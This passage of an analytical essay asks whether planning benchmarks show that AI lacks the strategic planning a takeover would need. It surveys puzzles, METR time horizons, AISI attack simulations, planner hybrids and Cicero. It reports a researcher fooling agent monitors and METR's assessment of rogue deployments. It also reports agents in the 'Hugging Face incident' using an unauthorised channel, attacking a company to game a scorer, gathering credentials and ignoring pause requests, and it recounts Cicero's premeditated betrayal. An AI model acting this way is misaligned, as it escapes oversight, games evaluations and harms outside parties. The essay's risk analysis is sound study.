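The researchers conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems. They may be right, but they tested only one model from each of two families, so they could not check whether larger or newer models in the same family do better. They propose better ways to divide tasks, checks on a plan during execution, and memory that reminds the agent of earlier constraints, all of which developers can try. If these remedies work, the failures were due to how people built agents in 2025 and are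 not the lasting limit that premise 3 requires.

### Twenty-five moves and 1,729 steps

Reasoning models broke down after 25 moves in one study, while GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift in another. These results don't conflict, because the studies are so different.

| Test | Models | What the models worked with |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-oss 120B | A map made of typed characters; up to 32,768 tokens |
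| Knowledge graphs | GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1, in two sizes each | A choice of links at each step; no reasoning models |
| Longer agent tasks | GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | Websites, computers, databases and robot arms |
| Long valid plans | Newer and larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Exact PDDL descriptions |

Differences between the models explain part of the gap, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5-mini is a smaller relative of GPT-5. But they can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek-R1 also solved many of the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues, and those tasks were much more complicated than a corridor.

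The form of the problem probably matters more than the number of steps. PDDL names every object, so a model planning for a lift can keep its place by the names of the passengers it has already delivered. A corridor of forty identical squares has no such names, so a model may lose its place more easily there, even though the plan is far shorter. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of the limits of planning ability.

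A single valid plan of 1,729 steps is a counterexample to the claim that language models *cannot* sustain a long plan, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. A falling accuracy curve describes that, and someone who needs a robot to work every day should care mostly about the curve.

Good evidence for a lasting limit would be scores that stayed flat on the same test across several generations of models, with similar tools and limits on reasoning, while other abilities improved. None of these studies provides that. The Rovers domain, where every model trailed far behind an ordinary classical planner, is a possible candidate for such a test. If much stronger models did no better there in a few years, the sceptic would have good evidence of a limit on that kind of problem. But scores have risen on most of the benchmarks that first inspired the argument.

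### Choosing the rhyme first

Test scores can't show what happens inside a model, and many people suspect that a system that writes one word at a time can't look ahead at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic examined this directly by identifying patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to particular concepts. The model is small and did not use extended reasoning.

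In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, the patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though this ruined the rhyme.

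The interventions matter because a pattern for "rabbit" could have been active without affecting the output. Changing it altered the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. So producing one token at a time did not prevent the model from representing an end point in advance and choosing intermediate words to reach it.

This is planning in a modest sense. The model looked ahead by one line of verse, in a form that must have appeared a huge number of times in its training data. It didn't have to track a changing state or deal with an opponent, and a bad choice would only have spoiled a rhyme. Kambhampati could reasonably say that it retrieved a rhyming word and then retrieved a phrase to go before it. The researchers also caution that their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment removes one argument that language models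 can never plan, but we can't infer from it that they can plan an everyday event, let alone a takeover.

### LeCun's planners

Miscounting squares may be a fault of particular models that later ones don't share. Compounding errors, if nobody could correct them, would be a fault of language models in general. Premise 3 requires a limit on AI as a whole, and neither fault would be one. Classical planners already plan well when given an exact description of a problem. It is harder to build a system that can learn how the world works and plan with what it has learned.

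LeCun has been trying to do this for years, and he set out a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The design centres on a "world model", a program that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. The world model uses a simplified internal description that keeps what matters for the task and leaves out details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The system proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the result, scores that result against its objectives, and adjusts the sequence until the score is good. It can then take the first action, observe what happens and plan again.

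Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop before he left the company, is an early example of the kind of learned planning that he says language models lack. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025 Meta reported that it could plan movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up new objects and placing them elsewhere. These tasks are much simpler than strategic planning.

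If LeCun is right about both language models and his alternative, AI will learn to plan, perhaps later than other companies expect.

LeCun's answer to the obvious worry is that such planners can be safe by design. Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests, and users can sometimes find wording that gets round the training. In his design, safety rules are part of the calculation that selects every action. Roughly, the system chooses actions to

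minimise *C*(ŝ) subject to *g*(ŝ) ≤ 0,

where ŝ is the predicted course of events, *C* measures how badly it meets the system's objectives, and *g* is above zero whenever an event breaks a safety rule. A household robot might have a rule against moving its arm quickly while holding a knife near a person. It would reject any plan that it predicted would break the rule, however well the plan served its other objectives. LeCun expects engineers to improve the rules gradually, as they made jet engines reliable.

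This has an advantage over training a model and hoping it generalises well, but the guarantee applies only to ŝ, the future the system predicts. If the world model fails to predict that a person will walk into the kitchen, the robot can break its rule even though its plan satisfied the rule in the calculation.

Better planning can make those mistakes more dangerous. If the safety check misses one harmful plan in a thousand, a planner that considers ten harmful plans will probably have all of them rejected. One that considers 10,000 should find about ten that pass, and if harmful plans happen to serve its objectives best, it will choose one of those. A rule such as "do not gain power over people" is also much harder to write as a function than a rule about knives. LeCun expects to build AI that plans well, so he has to solve these problems of controlling it, and he may be able to.

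## Whether planning benchmarks measure what a takeover would need

The classical planner Fast Downward solved every ordinary PlanBench problem in about a quarter of a second, and nobody worries that it will seize power. The three strong planners that Corrêa and colleagues ran solved only 26 to 29 of the 45 very large Blocksworld tasks, but classical planners solve all the small problems that first made language models look incapable. If a high score on those small problems made a system dangerous, classical planners would have been dangerous long before ChatGPT.

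Classical planners such as Fast Downward are harmless because a person has to do most of the work before the planner starts. Someone who wanted Fast Downward to plan a coup would have to write down every relevant action, with its preconditions and effects, in the planning language PDDL. "Bribe the minister" might require money and a corrupt minister, and its effect might be the minister's support. The hard part is finding out whether the minister is corrupt and predicting what she will do once she has the money. The program has only the information in the file, and it stops after printing a list of actions.

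So a high score is not sufficient for danger, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the 360 competition tasks are no more a sign of a coming takeover than Scorpion Maidu's are. This doesn't refute premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that the benchmarks measure the planning that a takeover needs, because the sceptic wants to infer from a low score that a system is harmless. That inference requires a high score to be necessary for danger, not sufficient.

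### Whether a good score is necessary

Of the 50 people who each tried one ordinary Blocksworld problem, 11 failed. Presumably most of those 11 can still organise a house move or hold down a job for years, and many people who have run large organisations would do no better on a problem in which they had to *feast* one object from another. So failing such a puzzle doesn't mean a person can't carry out a long project.

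A sceptic could answer that those 11 people were careless, and that nearly all of them would have managed with real blocks and a few minutes, so they had an underlying ability that GPT-4 lacked. That is probably right about the people. But a sceptic who argues this way concedes that we should judge a planner under the conditions in which it would normally act. A language model on PlanBench has to keep track of the whole arrangement in text, without tools, while the same model running as an agent could check where the blocks are, as a person with real blocks can.

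Planning benchmarks are easier than a takeover in some ways and harder in others. They give the system complete information and no opponents, so the sceptic's better argument is that a system that fails even there should do worse when someone is trying to stop it. But real tasks also remove some difficulties. An agent can try something, see that it didn't work and try again. It can often reach a real goal in many different ways, and it can draw on everything it has read about similar situations, whereas benchmarks that disguise familiar puzzles are designed to make that knowledge useless. A system could therefore be bad at disguised puzzles and still be fairly good at achieving real goals.

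Low scores are still some evidence of a broader weakness, since a system that can't keep track of five blocks may also lose track of other things. The puzzles measure a real part of planning, but how much that part matters can depend on the solver's circumstances.

### What the puzzles leave out

Suppose an AI system wanted to keep a rented computer cluster running without its developer's knowledge. It would not know who checked the bills, or how carefully. A classical planning problem lists every relevant fact, so it does not test whether a system can decide which unknowns are worth investigating, or act sensibly when investigating might attract attention.

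During a takeover attempt, the developer's security staff might notice something odd and change what they look for. Blocksworld doesn't test whether a planner can handle this, because nothing in it reacts to the planner's intentions. Against people, a plan that would work if nobody expected it can fail because it is the obvious one, so the planner has to consider what they believe it will do.

Some steps in a takeover would depend on other people's cooperation. An accountant might have to approve an invoice, for example, and trying to persuade her would have no fixed effect. Success would depend on her mood, her suspicions and many other things, and if the attempt failed, she might remember it.

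A takeover attempt would routinely meet setbacks. Even PlanBench's replanning test gives the model an accurate description of the new state. In the cluster example, the system might find only that its computers had stopped responding. It would have to work out whether the power had failed or someone had discovered it, since a sensible response to one could be disastrous if the other had happened.

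The system would also have to decide that the cluster was worth the risk. A planning puzzle comes with its goal, so the solver never has to choose it, consider whether an easier intermediate goal would do, or abandon it when conditions change. Much of strategy consists of these choices.

### How long a task can agents manage?

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, measures something closer to real work, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human working time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human working time at which it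 is predicted to succeed half the time.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's January estimates (METR 2026), and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. We therefore can't tell from the last row whether the true value is 17 hours or 60.

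A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that people can understand only if they remember what they have already tried.

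The gap between 50% and 80% reliability can be large. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the fitted curve for a task of length *t* has the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*b*). If *b* were 1, for instance, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours. On the same curve its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It does find that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

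Reliability matters a great deal for long plans. A plan that needed five tasks in a row, with no second attempts, would succeed about 3% of the time at 50% reliability per task and 33% of the time at 80%. But a model with a 50% average success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that could tell in advance which tasks it was good at could build a plan from those and do much better than its average success rate would imply.

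*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Planning puzzles hardly test this ability to revise a plan after a setback, and LeCun assumes models lack it when he argues that their errors compound.

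Time horizons and planning scores have risen together. GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 in both, so the puzzles had some relevance. Anyone who concluded from GPT-4's score in 2023 that it would make a poor autonomous agent was right. But language models were improving at almost everything in those years, so this doesn't show that skill at puzzles caused the longer horizons, or that the two will keep rising together.

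METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, so "16 hours" should not be read as two days of a conspirator's work. The people METR timed lacked the background knowledge of someone already working on the project, and METR compares them with new hires or freelancers. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and deceiving an official is an extremely messy one. Agents' scores also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

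The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's original tasks all involved software or research, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends in those fields but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude below 16 hours is about one minute, so a system could have a horizon of days for writing programs and of minutes for other work a takeover would require.

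### A simulated attack on an undefended network

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test with some of the structure of a real hostile operation. The test, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The attacker has to discover how the network is laid out, and each step depends on access gained in an earlier one.

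AISI built The Last Ones because its other cyber tests measured skills in isolation. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level single-skill tests, which no model could complete before April 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, it was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, but in only 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, AISI reported.

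With only ten attempts, a model that finishes 3 times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between 3 and 6 completions might be luck. It is much less doubtful that a model can finish at all. If the agents couldn't repeat a failed step, they would need about 98.4% reliability on each step to complete all 32 steps 60% of the time. They could repeat steps, so they probably weren't that reliable, but they must have recovered from many failures without losing track of the operation.

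More steps didn't always make an attack harder. "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only 7 steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but no model had completed it until the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither simulated target had staff watching for intruders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In July AISI said that its simulations still lacked these features, and it says we can't tell from the results how the models would do against a defended company. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

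That omission could matter a great deal, since a long operation's chance of success depends on how many mistakes go unnoticed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tries at each of 32 steps will almost certainly finish if it can retry freely, but it has less than one chance in a thousand if it is shut out after its first failure. Real defenses would fall between these two cases.

### Opponents who respond

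A game can have an opponent without being a test of strategic planning. AlphaGo plans against skilled humans who are trying to beat it, yet it is as harmless as the classical planner Fast Downward. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the program can practice against itself millions of times. A takeover would involve opponents whose knowledge and intentions are hidden, in a situation nobody has been in before.

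The most relevant evidence comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March of that year. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. In one test, they had to recreate a complex program without seeing its code. Agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

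That finding fits the idea that planning is several skills, and that AI agents have developed the ones with quick feedback first. A developer can generate large numbers of software problems and reward a model for each one it solves. It's much harder to reward a model for correctly predicting how a suspicious official will behave over the next six months, because someone has to wait that long or build a convincing imitation of the official. This is a reason to expect agents' skill at strategy to lag behind their programming, though it could still improve.

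METR based its judgement on evidence including information from the companies, six sets of tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It isn't a score that other researchers could easily reproduce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have withdrawn from the study without anyone announcing it. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

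METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

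One experiment suggests why secrecy is a particular problem for a system that plans in writing. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and, with modest effort, managed to disable or fool the programs that monitor the company's agents. Those programs were not reading the researcher's private notes and brainstorming, and METR says they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been.

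A reasoning model plans in its written reasoning. METR reports that the most capable models depended on written reasoning for hard tasks and could not carry out long chains of reasoning without it. The written reasoning that made language models much better at planning puzzles therefore also makes their plans easier for people to discover. This offers protection only while models need to write their reasoning in a form people can follow, and only if somebody reads it.

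### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 gave agents the chance to act together against real companies, which no benchmark had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

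The agents were trying to pass a test in which each had to break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says in a summary published under the same title that within hours of the first message, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers. But they had read about the test online and believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. In their written reasoning, the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

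The belief was false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer. Breaking into another company's systems did not raise the agents' scores.

The operation involved a good deal that Blocksworld leaves out. The agents couldn't see the scorer, so they designed experiments to learn about it. In some, one agent had to end its own attempt so that the rest could observe what happened. OpenAI describes agents dividing the work, with some looking for weaknesses and others coordinating. At one point an agent asked the others to wait while it prepared its next step, and they did.

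The agents also recovered from a serious setback. In early July their activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service, and staff repairing it wiped the messages without realising what they were for. Within days the agents had built a new channel. An alert from OpenAI's security monitoring led to their discovery on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't pursue a goal through many dependent steps in the real world. Having multiple agents helped, because when one got stuck, another could continue the work, much as retries in the 32-step simulation allowed for imperfect steps. But a takeover might also involve many copies of a system, so their combined ability is the relevant measure.

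The investigators found little sign of a long-term plan for power. As far as anyone could tell from their reasoning, the agents' aims went no further than the test. They made little effort to hide what they did from people, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer. A system that meant to keep its access for years would presumably have avoided knocking out a service its developers used every day. The agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

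Written reasoning can mislead readers about a model's motives, and the transcripts that the investigators studied covered about a week, while OpenAI says the unauthorised messages began in May. An elaborate hidden plan is still unlikely if METR is right that these models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. A few of the messages and plans might have meant more than they seemed to, but showing that would require evidence from the record.

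The agents' lack of a plan for power is evidence about their aims, whereas the sceptical argument is about what AI systems are able to do. In Baum's terms, the incident is mildly reassuring about dangerous goals but rather worrying about strategizing and hacking. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Carlsmith's argument gives reason to expect this sort of behaviour, since access helps with almost any goal, even passing a test.

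The incident seems to have happened partly because many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. In 2024, o1-preview's failure to recognise impossible puzzles wasted some computing time. In this incident, agents that kept trying apparently impossible tasks resorted to increasingly risky ways of solving them, and better strategic judgement might have led them to stop.

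The agents faced almost no informed opposition. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message channel in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were. The people who needed to see the agents' plans weren't reading them, although the plans were available. We can't infer from the agents' success how they would have done against defenders who understood what they faced, and METR's study of early 2026 suggests they would have done considerably worse.

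### The parts of strategic planning that each test covers

The four kinds of evidence cover different parts of what a takeover would need.

| | Planning puzzles | METR's time horizons | AISI's simulated attacks | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | Some, as in debugging | Yes | Yes |
| Opponents who respond | None | None | None | Some, but poorly informed |
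| Persuasion | None | None | None | Mostly of other agents |
| Revision after setbacks | Very little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of goals | None | Only intermediate steps | Only intermediate steps | Intermediate goals, some of them forbidden |

A long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can revise its plans on well-defined technical work. It gives little information about the agent's ability at politics or deception, and METR's current tasks can't properly measure horizons longer than 16 hours. Completing AISI's simulation shows that a model can sustain a long technical operation when its mistakes carry no penalty. A failure there would be more reassuring than a failure in Blocksworld, because a model that couldn't take over an undefended network would be unlikely to take over a defended one by the same means.

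The Hugging Face incident is the only one of the four that happened outside a controlled test, which makes it the hardest to generalise from. Nobody set the conditions or repeated it, so there is no success rate. It can show that coordinated action on this scale is possible, but not how often it would happen or how well it would work against an alert opponent.

Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that the planning benchmarks measure strategic planning. They measure one component of it, the ability to find a valid sequence of actions when all the facts are given. A takeover might succeed with a moderate amount of that ability if the AI had enough of the other components. Wang and colleagues found that errors of planning and memory came to dominate the failures in longer agent tasks. Those failures are more relevant than failures on obfuscated puzzles, but the agent tasks had no opponents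 either.

METR's finding that agents are weak at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries is better evidence for the sceptic than the puzzles are, because a takeover needs those abilities under premise 1 and METR tested much more capable models than GPT-4. It supports the modest conclusion that the AI agents of early 2026 could probably not have seized power against people trying to stop them. A sceptic who relies on this finding would have to change their mind if agents got better at those things, and METR expected them to improve quickly.

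## Plans supplied by search programs, other systems or people

METR's finding that agents are weak at strategic judgement would matter less if something else could plan for them. Premise 5 of the sceptical argument is that nothing else will supply the missing plans, but this is already false for planning puzzles. Since 2023, researchers have connected language models to programs that find or check plans, and the combinations often do far better than the models alone. It is less clear whether anything similar would work for a takeover.

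### Translation for a classical planner

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, treated PDDL as a foreign language. GPT-4 was bad at planning but good at translation, so they had it translate each problem and left the planning to Fast Downward. The system works like this:

1. A human expert writes the domain file, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. One file covers every problem in the domain.
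2. A user describes a particular problem in English.
3. GPT-4 writes the PDDL problem file, guided by one worked example in its prompt.
4. Fast Downward searches for a plan.
5. GPT-4 puts the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out.

One problem starts with five blocks in a single tower, and the goal specifies which block each of three blocks should rest on. When GPT-4 planned alone, it put one block on top of another and two steps later tried to put a third block in the same place. When it wrote the problem file instead, Fast Downward found a valid 12-step plan. GPT-4 needed the worked example to write the file correctly. Without it, GPT-4 invented a fact called "empty" where the domain file had "arm-empty", and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

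The researchers tested 20 problems in each of seven domains. These are the shares for which each method found a valid plan of any length:

| Domain | The job | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | Mix cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers | Carry objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storage | Move crates with hoists | 25% | 85% |
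| Termes | Build towers by climbing on them | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld | Replace flat tyres | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 alone solved 24 of the 140 problems, and LLM+P solved 97. Most of LLM+P's failures came from mistakes in the problem file. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left the tiles unconnected, so no plan existed.

LLM+P depends on a person to describe how the world works. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that help. One agent writes both PDDL files from an English description and a list of actions that omits their preconditions and effects. It can run VAL to find syntax errors and Fast Downward to look for a plan. A second agent then compares the plan with the English description, without seeing the PDDL, and reports any step that seems to break the rules. The first agent edits its files and tries again, for up to 50 iterations.

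The test had 106 problems in four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. Using the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 95 of them, or 89.6%. The same model solved 74.5% when it planned directly, and the better of two earlier PDDL-writing systems solved 45.3%. So handing a problem to a planner can give worse results than having the model plan directly, if the translation is poor enough. The results also depended heavily on the model. With Llama 4 Scout, PDDLCoder solved none of the problems, mainly because the model could rarely write valid PDDL. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

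In nine of PDDLCoder's 11 failures, Fast Downward found a plan, but the plan didn't work in the actual task. One or two of these may be due to a final conversion step, which spoiled about 2% of correct plans in a separate check. In the rest, the files presumably described the wrong problem, as GPT-5-mini's did when it wrote out the wrong corridor for a planner. Laule and colleagues give an example from a domain in which a robot moves rings between pegs. Language models often leave out the rule that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it, and a planner that isn't given this rule will pull out the bottom ring. Without the second agent to catch such errors, success in that domain fell from 93.3% to 40%.

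### Proposals and error messages

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, divide the work differently. The language model generates a complete candidate plan, and a set of "critics" check it for faults. A critic might be a simulator, the plan validator VAL, or a few lines of code that add up the cost of a holiday. Each critic that finds a fault returns a message, which may be just "try again" or a list of every error. A controller combines the messages into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes every critic that checks correctness, or when the attempts run out.

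Any plan that comes out of this loop is valid if the critics encode the rules correctly. But the loop may not produce a plan, because the model may never propose a good one. In tests by Kambhampati's group, success rose within 15 rounds to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics. It reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, because the model's proposals were seldom close enough to repair.

Better guesses should therefore make the loop much more useful, and o1's guesses were better. Valmeekam and colleagues ran both versions of o1 in a loop with a verifier on their hardest problems, for at most ten rounds.

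| Test | o1-preview alone | With verifier | o1-mini alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, solutions of 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Colouring a network of 20 points | 64% | 94% | 50% | 84% |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% | 1.7% | 41.1% |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 1% | 3.5% |

Some of this improvement comes simply from having several tries. If o1-preview had made seven unconnected attempts at each Blocksworld problem, with an average success rate of 23.6% per attempt, it would have solved at most

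1 − (1 − 0.236)⁷ ≈ 85%

of them. (The true figure would be lower, because retries help less when some problems are much harder than others.) It actually solved 98.2% in seven rounds, so the error messages probably helped as well. For Sokoban the same sum gives 61%, well above the 43.6% that o1-preview achieved, so there is no sign in those scores that the messages did anything beyond allowing another try.

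The loop raised the cost of 110 Blocksworld problems from about $52 to $139. But a good checker can also make an expensive model unnecessary. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini scored 97% with up to 50 rounds of checking, while o1-mini alone scored 94% and cost slightly more. This matters for premise 5 because checking a plan is much easier than finding one, so a system that plans badly may need only a reliable way to recognise its mistakes.

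### Guides for a search program

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) use a language model to improve the planner. A planner searches much faster with a heuristic, a function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Classical planners usually rely on general-purpose heuristics, such as one that estimates the distance as if actions never made anything false. People can write better heuristics for a particular domain, but this takes expertise and time.

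The researchers give a model the PDDL domain file, two sample tasks, heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes, and ask it for a heuristic written in Python. They send the same request 25 times, test the answers on 99 training tasks, and keep the best. A search program then uses that heuristic on every new task in the domain, without further help from the language model, always exploring next from the state with the lowest estimate.

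DeepSeek-R1's function for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block that is out of place and 2 for every block on top of it. In Sussman's problem, only A and B count, because the goal specifies their positions. If the search first lifts C off A, both A and B are out of place with nothing on them, so the estimate is 2. If it first picks up B, A still has C on top, so the estimate is 4. The search therefore continues from the state where it has lifted C, which is the correct first move.

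The researchers tested the functions on 720 tasks in the same eight domains as their later study of unaided models. All the planners in the table use the same basic search.

| Heuristic | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Standard general-purpose heuristic, same Python planner | 243 |
| Best general-purpose heuristic tested, in the much faster Fast Downward | 324 |
| Best heuristic from a specialised learning method, in Fast Downward | 371 |
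| Python functions by DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |

The largest Blocksworld task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test, so the functions worked on problems far bigger than those the researchers used to choose them. Their advantage over the standard heuristic varied by domain. In the same planner, DeepSeek-R1's function solved 66 of 90 Blocksworld tasks while the standard heuristic solved 24, but on Floortile it solved only 4 tasks while the standard heuristic solved 10. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

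A mistake by the model does less harm here than in LLM+P. A bad heuristic wastes time, but the search program still applies the rules of the domain correctly, so any plan it returns is valid. The program needs the complete rules, however. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the approach to problems that are hard to express in PDDL by using rules written as ordinary program code, but the search still can't start until that code is written.

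### Cicero

These systems all solve problems without opponents, but Meta's Cicero, from 2022, played the board game Diplomacy against other players. Each turn, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Their promises are not binding. A player needs allies to gain territory, but only one player can win outright, so alliances tend to end in betrayal.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero separates planning from writing messages. A planning module predicts what every player will do, using the board and the conversation so far. It then chooses moves for Cicero and moves for Cicero to seek from the player it is messaging. A language model writes a message based on these planned moves. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, the model might ask the neighbour for support there. Filters discard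 messages that make no sense or would hurt Cicero's position, and the planning module updates the planned moves after every message.

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and it didn't have to work out which moves were legal or wise. In 40 games against people in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

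Baum cites the Diplomacy system as a case where planning algorithms made up for a language model's weak strategizing. He suggests that the most viable way for language models to be involved in a takeover may be as components of a system, though he adds that the language model might not be an important part of it.

Cicero's wins seem to have come from strategy more than talk. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero won nearly all of them, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a machine. The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. The best form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards victory) than random messages did, a difference that might be due to chance.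 Playing France rather than Russia gained it 2.8 more. However, copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people.

Cicero could be "less deceptive than people" and still deceive them. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, first planned with Germany to betray England and only then made an alliance with England, which the paper calls premeditated. Cicero is therefore a fairly direct counterexample to premise 5, within the small world of a game. Its language model couldn't have devised a winning strategy, but the complete system outplayed people who were trying to beat it.

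### The missing model of society

Cicero's planner had advantages that no one planning a takeover would have. It had all the rules and the full board position, and could compute the exact result of any set of moves. It also learned to predict people from records of 125,261 human games, and no comparable records of AI takeovers exist. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that practice against copies of itself would not have been enough for Cicero. An earlier program that learned this way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several humans, because it had not learned the conventions that human allies expect.

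The main objection to having a search program supply the missing plans is that a classical planner needs a correct model of its world, and nobody has one of human society. Even bribing one minister is hard to write down as an action with fixed effects. A takeover would need many such actions, and some of their effects would depend on what people had heard that week. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they say a simulator can replace a verifier, "but someone has to write that simulator too".

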